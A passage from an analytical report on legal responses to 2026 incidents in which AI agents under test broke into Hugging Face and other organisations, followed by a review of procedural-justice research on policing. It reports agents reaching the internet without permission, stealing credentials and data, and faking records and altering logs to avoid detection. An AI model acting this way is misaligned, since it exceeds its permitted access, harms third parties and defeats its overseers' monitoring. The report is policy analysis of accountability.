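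Kajunju's argument is strongest against OpenAI. If the company knew about the German site by June, the July attack was not its first warning. Blumenthal's letter also quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". But the department's policy seems to require knowing that an agent is inside a particular company's servers without permission, not just that it might hack someone. Courts treat *wilful blindness* as knowledge, though only when a defendant believed that something was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The staff who handled the alerts of 27 June and 5 July may have done that, or they may have misjudged the alerts, and only someone with access to the company's internal records could find out which.

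### The Justice Department and Congress

Federal law enforcement showed little public interest in pursuing break-ins by AI agents. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should spend its resources on people who create AI models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". According to Tucker, Todd Blanche, the attorney general, did not plan to regulate AI but promised to investigate anyone in the field who broke criminal law. The White House had cited the hacking law in an executive order telling prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers. The administration was evidently prepared to treat AI hacking as a crime when a person directed it.

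Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told a House committee on 15 September that AI developers should be "liable for what they build and generate", and opposed exempting them from liability. Relying on liability would leave much of the enforcement to private plaintiffs and the states.

Members of Congress mostly wrote letters. Casar first wrote to OpenAI on 10 August. The company replied on 31 August, and two days later he told it the reply was insufficient. OpenAI had not released its logs or said how often its models had reached the internet without permission. Casar had also asked whether the company had shared information about the attack with law enforcement or any other government agency, and OpenAI named none in its reply. He asked for full answers by 15 September. Blumenthal wrote on 9 September that the break-ins "could be considered a federal crime" and set a deadline of 24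 September. Other House Democrats asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for their incident logs. Letters from individual members have no legal force, so a company can choose how much to answer. A committee can issue subpoenas, which makes the Senate investigation opened by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, potentially more serious.

Hawley chaired the hearing at which Ohm testified. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, identifies the panel as a Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Around the same time Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. As 葉 describes it, the bill would amend the hacking law in three ways:

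- Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
- Developers would face both kinds of liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against either.

The words "should have known" would remove most of the difficulty of proving intent. A prosecutor would only have to prove that the company had ignored a capability it ought to have recognised and had taken too few precautions, even if nobody there knew about the particular break-in. Murphy said executives could go to prison. Negligence is a demanding standard for a criminal penalty, since people usually pay damages for it and are seldom jailed.

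The bill could not apply to the attacks that prompted it, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Bailey also doubted that an amendment would help, since laws of this kind are supposed to be technology-neutral. The bill's political prospects are also uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House.

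### Why state AI laws did not require a report

California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", but legislators defined the term with disasters in mind. According to Newsroom America, to qualify, an incident must generally cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or involve deception by a model that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

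According to LawAI, California's SB 53 covers four categories of incident. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control of a model each count only if they lead to death or injury. A catastrophe counts if it involves 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, provided this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

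The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the category on deception could plausibly apply. According to Casar, investigators found agents faking records and trying to alter logs to avoid detection. But the developer is the first to judge whether this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and it has an obvious reason to decide that it didn't.

Even when an incident is reportable, SB 53 requires the company to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. California's emergency services office cannot use the law to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

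MIT Technology Review attributed these gaps to intense industry lobbying. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required broader incident reports and annual audits. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and the legislature later passed the narrower SB 53. The governor has since issued an executive order asking state agencies to propose a definition that includes attacks like the one on Hugging Face. LawAI recommends that developers report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, even if it causes no harm, and that the state gain the power to compel records and testimony.

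### State investigations and lawsuits

State officials turned to older laws. The coalition of 15 states that the Pennsylvania Attorney General joined, along with Alabama, Montana and California, used consumer protection laws to demand information from OpenAI. Legislators wrote those laws to catch companies that cheat their customers, so the laws are awkward to use for investigating an AI system that attacks a third party.

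California has gone furthest. In early September, Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Bonta had opened an investigation. A year earlier, he had helped clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments. His office had issued subpoenas by 5 October, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks*, and Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

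The complaint relies on California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger or disrupt a community. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta wants civil penalties and a court order requiring the company to fix the problem.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta does not have to prove that anyone knew the agents were inside Hugging Face. The same facts can therefore support a strong civil case even if a criminal case based on them would be weak. The allegations remain unproven, and it is uncertain whether a court will treat testing AI models as a public nuisance.

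Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI concerns whether ChatGPT played a role in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University (ConsumerAffairs, 2026), not the intrusions. James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, filed a separate civil suit on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the risks ChatGPT poses to the public, including children. In late September he asked the judge in that case to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it added safety measures, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026).

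Rohrer (2026) reported in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* that Uthmeier had expanded the earlier probe to consider possible criminal charges. Espy (2026) reported in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* that he has also proposed a law creating criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes. He may doubt that Florida's existing criminal law covers these companies.

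### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told CNN that the attack was a crime, but his company decided not to sue. Delangue said it lacked the resources, and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead.

A civil claim would have avoided some of the difficulties that a prosecutor faces, because a plaintiff alleging negligence need not prove intent and the standard of proof is lower. Gabriel Weil, of the University of Houston Law Center, saw plausible grounds for arguing that OpenAI had been negligent in failing to use a stronger test environment and monitor it better. But a lawsuit costs money and may take years, which favours a wealthier defendant. A victim that cannot afford to sue depends on public authorities to enforce its rights, so the difference in wealth matters more when those authorities do not act.

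By 30 September, OpenAI faced a private lawsuit over its agents' attacks, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). Anthropic was warning at the time that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question.

### The European Commission's planned investigations

The European Commission had AI-specific powers it could plausibly use. OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but not about RubyGems. According to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, announced this in October.

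On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations might open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. If it found a breach, it could fine them up to 3% of turnover, a power it has had since August.

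Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and the intrusions happened during tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, which probably does not describe agents that escaped from one. People who spoke to Bloomberg suggested instead treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

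The Commission's legal position on OpenAI is stronger than it might have been if only unreleased models had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, but LawAI points out that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released that model on 9 July, before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The release date matters less if, as some legal scholars argue, a model intended for the European market must comply from the start of its development and only enforcement waits until launch.

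The European duty to report incidents has a weakness similar to California's. The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Of these, only harm to property could plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack, and the act appears to cover only physical property. The Commission's guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches", but the guidelines do not bind the courts. OpenAI may have reported the attack because it thought it had to, or because it had already disclosed the attack publicly.

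### Is there a double standard?

The journalist Matt Stoller argues that the rule of law in America now works as "guilty until proven wealthy". In an essay that Belshaw (2026) quotes in *Big Tech & AI*, he blames a failure to enforce existing laws on the powerful, and says that new laws will fail for the same reason. His example is Aaron Swartz, a programmer who died in 2013 before he could be tried. Federal prosecutors had charged Swartz under the hacking law, among others, for downloading academic articles in bulk. Stoller writes that if prosecutors could charge Swartz, they could also charge OpenAI.

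Stoller, however, was comparing Swartz with OpenAI's copying of newspaper articles, not with the 2026 intrusions. He says unsealed court documents show OpenAI admitting that it got around paywalls to collect text. If so, people at the company chose to do this, as Swartz chose to download the articles, and his case is much closer in intent to OpenAI's copying than to the Hugging Face attack. The two may still differ in law. The Supreme Court narrowed the hacking act in 2021, and the Justice Department adopted a more cautious charging policy in 2022, so a programmer who did the same as Swartz today might not face the same charges. Even so, Stoller's example deserves a more careful answer than the usual comparison between OpenAI and a ransomware gang.

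The intrusions differ from ordinary hacking mainly in intent. The harm was similar in kind, since agents stole credentials and data, although they demanded no ransom. The evidence is harder to compare because most of what the public knows about the companies' intentions comes from the companies, and California says that OpenAI has resisted its attempts to learn more.

A lack of proven intent can justify not charging anyone, but it isn't a reason not to investigate. Police investigate a broken window before they know what the intruder intended. Federal prosecutors could use a grand jury to obtain OpenAI's internal messages from 27 June and 5 July and question the people who wrote them. The FBI may be doing this quietly, but if it isn't, the wording of the hacking law isn't the reason.

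Patel's priority is also narrower than the law. Under the act, guilt depends on whether the defendant intended the access, not why someone built the tool. If employees at a developer noticed that a lawfully built model had entered another company's servers, and let the test continue because the results were interesting, they might well have committed a crime, but Patel's approach would give the FBI no reason to investigate. He also described this priority in September, after the companies had begun to disclose their intrusions, whereas the department's rule about proving knowledge was already in place. As worded, the priority would protect a start-up as much as OpenAI, though there is no comparable case against a start-up to confirm this.

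On present evidence, the wording of the law is probably the main reason there have been no federal charges. A more aggressive attorney general would have faced the same difficulty over intent and might well have lost. If there is no federal investigation, that is because officials chose not to open one. States received no reports because legislators, under pressure from the industry, set high thresholds for reporting. People who see only that nobody has been punished cannot easily tell these causes apart.

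Authorities may also be treating AI companies unequally. California has sued only OpenAI, which has the longest record of known incidents, so starting there is defensible. It is less obvious why the Commission's reported inquiries cover Anthropic but not Google, when each company's model hacked at least three organisations during tests. The timing of the disclosures or the legal status of the models might explain the difference, but outsiders can't judge that unless the Commission gives its reasons.

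## How people judge whether an authority acts fairly

Most people will never read the hacking law or OpenAI's logs, but many will still judge whether the authorities have been fair. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1970s, though mostly by asking people about their own dealings with an authority.

### Having a say

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker founded this line of research with a 1975 book on disputes settled by a third party, such as a judge. In *An Integrative Framework*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) credit them with showing that a procedure affects both how people react to the result and what they think of whoever decided it. Thibaut and Walker distinguished *decision control*, control over the final decision, from *process control*, the chance to present evidence beforehand. People who take a dispute to court give up decision control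 but can keep process control.

As Sevier (2019) recounts in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, Thibaut and Walker took the main aims of legal dispute resolution to be establishing the truth and doing justice. On this view, people value process control because presenting their evidence helps them get a fair result.

An experiment in *Decision Control and Process Control Effect Procedural Fairness* suggests that this is only part of the reason. The researchers placed 119 undergraduates in apparent conflicts with other students and varied how much process control each participant had, whether the decision was binding, and whether the participant won. Participants thought a procedure fairer when it gave them more process control, even if the decision was not binding. A participant who could ignore the decision had less need to influence it, so being heard probably mattered for some other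 reason too.

### Leventhal's six rules

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a broader set of standards. Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), summarises them as six rules:

- **Consistency:** treat different people alike, and treat people the same way over time.
- **Bias suppression:** keep favouritism and other outside influences out of the decision.
- **Accuracy:** reach decisions that are objectively good.
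- **Correctability:** provide a way to put wrong decisions right.
- **Representativeness:** let the people affected take part.
- **Ethicality:** follow general standards of fairness and morality.

Only representativeness overlaps with Thibaut and Walker's theory. A van driver who speaks for an hour at a parking appeal has plenty of process control, but the procedure is still biased if the driver loses because the official's brother owns a rival firm.

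The rules can also conflict. A magistrate who fits each sentence to the individual offender may make better decisions, but will give very different sentences for the same crime. The enforcement pyramid has the same drawback, because a regulator that fits its response to each company's record looks inconsistent to outsiders.

In four early studies, people affected by decisions cared most about consistency. One of the studies, which Tyler co-wrote, separated consistency over time from consistency between people and found that consistency between people mattered more. People judge this kind of consistency when they compare how OpenAI and an ordinary hacker are treated.

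### Fair treatment as a sign of standing

E. Allan Lind and Tyler offered a different explanation in 1988 for why people care about being heard. In their *group-value* account, people get part of their identity from the groups they belong to, from the family to the state, so they look for signs of how the group regards them, including how its officials treat them. A driver feels like a valued member of society when an officer listens and explains, while young or poor people feel that they rank low when an officer harasses them.

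The group-value account would explain why rudeness can offend a driver who gets off with a warning, and why the students wanted a say in decisions they could ignore. It is harder to apply to AI enforcement, where the official is listening to a company's lawyers. An onlooker might still draw a conclusion about their own standing by imagining how the same official would have treated them. The owner of a small software business might feel slighted by leniency towards OpenAI, while someone who sees the company as a source of national strength might not. The account gives a reason to expect such reactions, but it was developed to explain people's own encounters.

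### Tyler's model and the Chicago study

Tyler's later work reduces the standards to four: voice, neutrality (which includes explaining the rules), respect and trustworthy motives. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler and Mentovich (2023) group voice and neutrality under the quality of decision-making, and respect and trustworthy motives under the quality of personal treatment.

The four standards are the starting point of a causal model. If officials treat people fairly, people see the treatment as fair and then come to regard the authority as legitimate, which for Tyler and Mentovich means feeling obliged to obey it and having confidence in it. People who see it as legitimate accept its decisions more readily, obey the law more and cooperate more.

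The best-known evidence comes from a study in Chicago, which Tyler reported in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). In spring 1984 he interviewed 1,575 randomly chosen residents by telephone. A year later he interviewed 804 of them again to see how their views had changed. His analysis of personal experience covered only those who had recently had significant dealings with the police or courts, 652 people in the first round and 291 in the second. Of the 652, 47% had called the police for help, 31% had been stopped and 23% had gone to court.

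Tyler asked people how often they broke everyday laws, such as those on speeding and littering, so the study measured self-reported lawbreaking. He also asked about the risk of punishment, their sense of obligation to obey and their own moral views. In *Obeying the Law in America*, he reports that both legitimacy and personal morality influenced compliance. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015) report in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States* that the perceived risk of punishment also mattered, but less than legitimacy did, and that a later national survey found the same. Legitimacy in turn depended more on whether people thought the procedure was fair than on whether they liked the result or thought it fair.

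In *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of the book, Hamilton (1991) praised the data as unusually rich but warned that causal models are theories and that other models might fit the same figures. The results from the repeat interviews, which rest on the smallest samples, most needed replication. Researchers still dispute whether fair treatment causes compliance.

The Chicago interviews also showed which standards people applied to their own treatment. Seven made a separate difference:

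1. how hard the authorities tried to be fair
2. their honesty
3. whether they behaved ethically
4. the chance to state one's case
5. the quality of the decision
6. the chance to correct errors
7. whether the authorities were biased

Consistency was not among the criteria that mattered in Tyler's Chicago study, although earlier studies had ranked it first. One likely reason is that a driver stopped by the police seldom knows how the officer treated the previous driver. People who follow AI enforcement in the news, by contrast, can compare cases but cannot see how officials behaved. Tyler found that the standards people used varied with the situation rather than with the kind of person, so consistency may well matter more to these onlookers than it did to people in Chicago.

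### Lawfulness, effectiveness and fair results

Bottoms and Tankebe accept that procedure matters but think the model leaves out half of the relationship. In their view, legitimacy is a continuing exchange in which those in power claim the right to rule, their audiences respond, and those in power adjust the claim. Suppose a regulator closes a case against an AI company and says only that it has followed the law. If the public objects, the regulator might publish its reasons, which people might then dispute. A survey taken at any one point would record only the public's response at that point.

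*The anatomy of police legitimacy* argues that this account needs refining, partly because the police depend on others to authorise and endorse their claims. The same is true of AI enforcement. A prosecutor who promises to treat everyone alike will sound less convincing if the head of the FBI has publicly set a narrower priority.

Bottoms and Tankebe also object that people expect more than fair procedure. In a 2021 chapter of the collection by Meyerson and colleagues, they name four things that citizens of democracies often expect of the police and courts. These are procedural justice, distributive justice, lawfulness (officials use only the powers the law gives them) and effectiveness (officials do their job reasonably well).

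How much each expectation matters varies from place to place. In several African countries where the state is weak, for example, people judged the police mainly by whether they could keep basic order. People may similarly expect an AI regulator that seldom detects a breach to show that it can enforce the law at all.

The chapter also describes an American survey by Kearns and colleagues (2019), who asked 1,900 people what "legitimacy" meant to them when they thought about the police. The most common answer was following the law, which 37% mentioned. Honesty came next at 19%, while 11% mentioned fairness and 9% effectiveness. People's definitions of legitimacy may differ from what changes their opinion of the police. Still, the answers suggest that an enforcer cannot rely on courtesy and a fair hearing alone.

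### Judging from a distance

Many people have opinions about authorities they never meet. More than half of the Chicago sample had no personal dealings with the police or courts in the previous year. Without a recent encounter to go by, people have to guess at an authority's motives.

Researchers disagree about whether findings about people's personal experience with authorities also apply to distant institutions. James Gibson analysed a national survey and found that views of the US Supreme Court's procedures did not explain whether people complied with its decisions. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski reanalysed the same data and argued that fair procedure raised compliance indirectly, by increasing the Court's legitimacy. Gibson thought this plausible only for people who had dealt with legal authorities themselves. He argued that other people mostly form their view of an institution in childhood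 and judge its procedures in light of that view. A 1993 experiment by Jeffery Mondak supported Gibson's position, though Bottoms and Tankebe think Mondak may have dismissed Tyler's explanation too hastily.

Tyler's *Governing Amid Diversity* (1994) found strong evidence that people's judgements of procedure influence how legitimate they think a national political institution is. It also found that people of different ethnicity, gender, education, age, income and ideology used the same standards to judge procedures.

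People who share standards can still disagree completely about what they have seen. The British criminologist Peter Waddington and colleagues showed 34 focus groups video clips of real encounters between police and citizens. People often cited the same moment in a clip to support opposite conclusions, and their age, gender, ethnicity and class did not readily explain the difference. In one clip, an officer taking a statement from an elderly robbery victim glanced at his watch. One viewer thought he was rushing the man, while another thought he was noting the time for his report. Viewers also guessed what had happened before the clip and what might happen next. A news story about an AI company leaves people far more to guess, because it seldom shows an official doing anything.

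People judge an authority's fairness partly by their political views. In a French survey by Sebastian Roché and Guillaume Roux (2017), political attitudes and values were the strongest predictors of whether people thought the police unfair. Those with right-wing or punitive views thought the police fairer. Opinions of AI enforcement may likewise depend on what people already think of technology companies and the government in power.

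Other people's experiences also affect whether someone sees an authority as fair. Charles Epp and colleagues (2014) studied American drivers whom the police had stopped. Black drivers often knew from friends and relatives that officers used minor violations as an excuse to investigate them. They watched for signs that this was happening to them, and when it seemed to be, an officer's politeness did not calm them. White drivers had less reason for suspicion and worried mainly about getting a ticket. Courtesy may do little to change the minds of people who already expect unequal treatment, and a well-worded statement from an AI regulator might do no better.

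Even people who take part in an encounter judge its fairness unreliably. Robert Worden and Sarah McLean (2017) compared video recordings of 411 police encounters in Schenectady, New York, with what the citizens later said about them. Independent observers' ratings of the officers' fairness explained no more than 12% of the variation in citizens' judgements. In the fullest analysis, observed unfairness still lowered those judgements, but observed fairness no longer raised them. If people watching a regulator react the same way, one visible favour to a company could do more damage than many fair decisions could repair.

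Better performance may not raise public confidence much either. Tyler and colleagues note that violent crime in the United States fell by 48% in the two decades after 1993. Yet the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the police barely changed, from 52% in 1993 to 53% in 2014. Many things influence these figures, but they suggest that an enforcer can improve considerably without gaining much public confidence.

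### Which rules leniency seems to break

Apparent leniency breaks Leventhal's consistency rule more obviously than his other rules. An onlooker sees an ordinary hacker go to prison while an AI company faces no charge for what looks like the same act. The hacker and the company differ in intent, but that justifies the different treatment only to people who think intent should count.

People also judge an authority on bias suppression, because when they notice a difference in treatment, they look for a reason. AI companies' wealth and usefulness to governments can arouse suspicion even without evidence that any official has shown favouritism. Bias and inconsistency can occur separately. Two honest prosecutors may treat similar cases differently because they weigh the evidence differently. A regulator that let off every AI developer would treat developers consistently but could still be biased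 towards the industry.

Leniency may also break the other rules, though this is harder to see from outside. If investigators never ask for a company's internal messages, their decision may be inaccurate. A convicted hacker can appeal, but in the United States almost nobody can appeal against a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges, so a mistake in the company's favour is harder to correct. The company's lawyers can put its case to officials in private, while its victims may get no similar chance. A secret deal would break the ethicality rule even if its terms were reasonable.

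Some people will object to the result itself. They may think a company that caused this much harm deserves punishment, however carefully officials decided not to charge it. Bowers and Robinson (2012), in *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice*, separate objections to the result from objections to the procedure. They use *legitimacy* for the standing a justice system gains from fair procedure, and *moral credibility* for the standing it gains by punishing people as the community thinks they deserve. A system can have one without the other, and where they conflict, Bowers and Robinson tentatively put moral credibility first.

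Researchers disagree about how to classify complaints that an authority distributes services or punishment unfairly. Sunshine and Tyler, in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support* (2003), treat the fair distribution of police services as an instrumental concern, like the risk of punishment and police success in fighting crime. Bottoms and Tankebe reply in a 2021 chapter that an instrumental judgement weighs future costs and benefits, whereas someone who objects to unfair distribution is judging whether the authority still has the moral right to its power. Their example is the Black Lives Matter movement, which they think is driven mainly by how disproportionately police kill African Americans, rather than by the procedure behind each shooting. Their argument seems right for AI enforcement as well, because a person angry that OpenAI escaped charges usually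 has nothing to gain from a prosecution.

People may not separate complaints about procedure from complaints about outcomes. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* sets out the argument that people use fair procedure as a sign that a court has found the truth and punished justly. People watching AI enforcement usually know the result but little about the procedure, so they may do the reverse and infer from a lenient result that the procedure was corrupt. A poll on whether regulators follow fair procedures could therefore be measuring anger about the outcome.

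Whether people object to the procedure or the outcome matters to a regulator deciding how to respond. Someone whose complaint is procedural might accept a decision not to charge OpenAI if independent investigators had examined its records and prosecutors had explained their reasons. Someone who thinks the company deserved punishment might fully believe the same explanation and still be angry.

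## Whether fair procedures make people and firms comply

Tyler's model claims that fair treatment raises an authority's perceived legitimacy and that perceived legitimacy makes people more likely to obey. Either claim could be true without the other. A driver might think better of the police after a courteous stop but speed again the next morning. Another might think no better of the police but slow down because the officer mentioned a fatal crash on that road.

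People who read about a fair official usually think better of that official, but there is much less evidence that a fair encounter improves their view of the whole institution. The evidence that fair treatment makes people comply comes mostly from what they say about their own obedience, because few researchers have changed how an authority treats people and then counted offences.

### The dispute over cause and effect

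Surveys quite consistently link fair treatment, legitimacy and obedience. *Why do people cooperate with the police and criminal courts?* (2026) found that procedural justice was consistently the strongest predictor of police legitimacy in nationally representative surveys from 30 countries. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement research* cites research on New Yorkers that, like Tyler's Chicago study, found that legitimacy mattered more to behaviour than the risk of punishment did.

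In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that such findings do not show that fair treatment makes people obey the law. Most surveys measure attitudes and behaviour at the same time, so causation could run in the other direction. People who already respect the police may see an officer's conduct as fair, and people who break the law may excuse themselves by calling the police unfair. A third factor, such as upbringing, could also shape both attitudes and behaviour. Very few studies had tested whether offending falls when police treat people better.

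Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed the newer research and reached much the same conclusion. They found encouraging signs that training changes officers' attitudes and that community policing improves public opinion of the police, but still no good evidence of an effect on crime.

Tyler replied to the original critique in 2017. According to *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* (Trinkner and colleagues, 2019), he largely agreed that nobody had established the causal chain for policing and pointed to the shortage of experiments. Nagin and Telep responded that more experiments would not answer their main objection. They think people's views of the police build up over a lifetime from history, culture, community and family, so one or two encounters should not change them much. They also doubt that courtesy can reduce crimes such as robbery,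 because the laws against such crimes have their own legitimacy. They still want police to treat people fairly for its own sake.

The argument about robbery is weaker for AI law. Almost everyone learns in childhood that robbery is wrong, but a rule such as California's requirement that a developer send the state a summary of its risk assessments is new and technical. People have less reason to respect such a rule apart from the authority behind it, so the authority's conduct could matter more.

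Trinkner and colleagues tested for reverse causation in an experiment with 393 New Hampshire teenagers who had answered surveys about the police and their own delinquency up to 31 months earlier. The teenagers read about Edward, who asks the police for a permit to play music in a park. The officer always refuses, but in some versions he listens to Edward's reasons and in others he cuts him off. The versions also differ in whether the police always enforce the rule or gave Edward's friend a permit because his parents knew an officer.

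Both changes affected how fair and legitimate the officer seemed. Listening had the larger effect, but favouritism towards the friend also clearly made the officer seem less fair and legitimate, even though Edward got the same answer either way. The favouritism is closer to the complaint about AI companies than what most of this research studies.

The evidence on reverse causation was mixed. The teenagers' earlier opinions of the police did not predict how fair they thought the officer was, which supports Tyler. But those opinions did predict how legitimate they thought he was, even when the opinions were nearly three years old. Teenagers who reported more delinquency sometimes judged the officer less fair, though the pattern was inconsistent. The experiment did not measure later obedience, so it did not test the second claim.

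Onlookers can also react to how police treat someone else. In *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’*, participants who assessed an unfair encounter rated police legitimacy at 2.80 on average, compared with 3.28 for those who assessed a fair one. This evidence is useful for AI enforcement because nearly everyone is an onlooker to it, but these first reactions may fade.

### Roadside trials

The best-known field test took place in Queensland, Australia, in 2009 and 2010. Researchers randomly split 60 roadside breath-testing operations into two equal groups. In one group, officers gave the usual test, which took less than 20 seconds. In the other, officers followed a script in which they told drivers that the stop was random, explained why they worried about drink-driving, asked for drivers' views and thanked them.

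Drivers who heard the script thought the stop was fairer. CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, an entry in a US government database of evaluations, reports that 17.4% of them said the stop had changed their views of the police, compared with 12.5% of the other drivers. But the questionnaire did not record whether their views had improved or worsened. Drivers returned only 13.2% of the 21,000 questionnaires.

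In *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012) found a tiny effect on compliance, 0.07 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen driver who heard the script would score higher than a randomly chosen driver who did not about 52 times in 100. The compliance measure covered only whether drivers said they had done what the officer told them during the stop, not whether they later drove sober.

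A Scottish trial modelled on this one did not replicate its results. MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, randomly assigned 20 road policing units during a Christmas safety campaign. Officers in half the units had to include key messages in each stop and give drivers a leaflet. Drivers' ratings of fairness and satisfaction improved in the ordinary units but not in the units using the messages. The gap was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and only 6.6% of drivers returned the questionnaire. The intervention had no detectable effect on general trust in the police or police legitimacy.

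The trials' results probably differed partly because police in the two places ordinarily handled stops differently. The usual Queensland stop involved almost no conversation, so the script added a good deal. Scottish officers already explained themselves and tried to put drivers at ease, and every question about the stop got positive answers from at least 80% of drivers. The extra messages may have made officers sound rehearsed or kept drivers waiting. MacQueen and Bradford could not tell which, and later work found that misunderstandings had also kept the police from running the Scottish trial as planned. An AI regulator that gives no reasons for its decisions may therefore gain more from explaining them than one that already does.

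Fair treatment by an officer may not improve people's opinions of the police as a whole, or even make the encounter seem fairer. In a Turkish experiment with 458 speeding drivers, those whom officers treated fairly thought better of the encounter but not of traffic police in general. Terpstra and van Wijck (2021) analysed 218 cases in a Dutch field trial and found no evidence that fairer conduct by officers led people to perceive more fairness.

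A second Queensland trial measured later offences rather than opinions. In 2017, about 8,200 drivers caught by speed cameras received a letter with their fine, while about 7,900 received only the fine. The letter gave the number of deaths and injuries from speeding and explained how officials set speed limits and how the state spends fine revenue. Over the next year, drivers aged 25 and over who got the letter were 11% less likely to receive another speeding fine. The letter made no difference to younger drivers or to other traffic offences.

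This is some of the best evidence that a fairer procedure can change conduct, and it comes from a written notice, which is also how regulators usually communicate. But the letter gave drivers a reason to slow down as well as a reason to think the system fair. Official records show what drivers did afterwards, but not whether they thought better of the police.

### Training police in three cities

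*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a more ambitious trial in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. The researchers chose 120 residential streets with high crime and randomly assigned half to officers with 40 hours of training in procedural justice and half to officers with only a half-day's training in ordinary tactics. The trial lasted nine months in each city and involved 28 officers.

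Observers who did not know which officers had received the training rode along on 129 shifts and saw trained officers listen more, act more neutrally and show more respect. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests. Recorded crime was 14% lower on their streets than on the comparison streets during the trial. Calls from the public about crime fell by less, and that difference could have been due to chance. The gap in recorded crime was smaller after the trial ended, and it could also have been due to chance.

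However, residents did not come to see the police as more legitimate, either on their own street or across the city. They also did not rate police procedures as fairer, although they were less likely than residents of the comparison streets to think that officers harassed people or used too much force. If fair treatment reduced crime here, it apparently did so through a different mechanism from the one in Tyler's model. Fewer arrests could themselves lower recorded crime, but the fall in crime was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests in either group.

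The trial may have missed a change in legitimacy because residents also saw untrained officers, who still answered emergency calls on the same streets and supplied roughly half of police time there. An AI regulator would have a similar problem if it explained its decisions carefully while prosecutors in the same country did not explain theirs.

*Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises a review that pooled 28 studies of police training. In eight evaluations, the odds of compliance and cooperation were 1.62 times as high where officers had used procedural justice. The odds ratio for legitimacy was 1.58 in seven evaluations, but it was not statistically significant. The two estimates are almost the same size and differ mainly in precision, so the review does not show that training leaves legitimacy unchanged.

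### Does legitimacy explain the effect?

In *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025), 2,003 American adults read different accounts of a traffic stop. Those who read about better treatment saw the police as more legitimate but were no more inclined to comply.

*Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026) repeated the experiment with a representative Dutch sample. Better treatment was again associated with higher perceived legitimacy, but the study also tested whether the treatment was the cause. Readers who learn that an officer was rude may also imagine, for instance, that the stop took place in a rough area. The researchers therefore asked about details that the officer's manner should not have affected, and found from the answers that the stories had varied more than just the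 treatment. When people explained in their own words why they would trust or obey the officer, they often cited what society generally expects rather than anything the officer had done.

The Dutch result suggests that much obedience is a habit that no single authority creates or can easily destroy. This is reassuring for a regulator that has made one unpopular decision, but it also limits how much compliance the regulator can gain by treating people more fairly.

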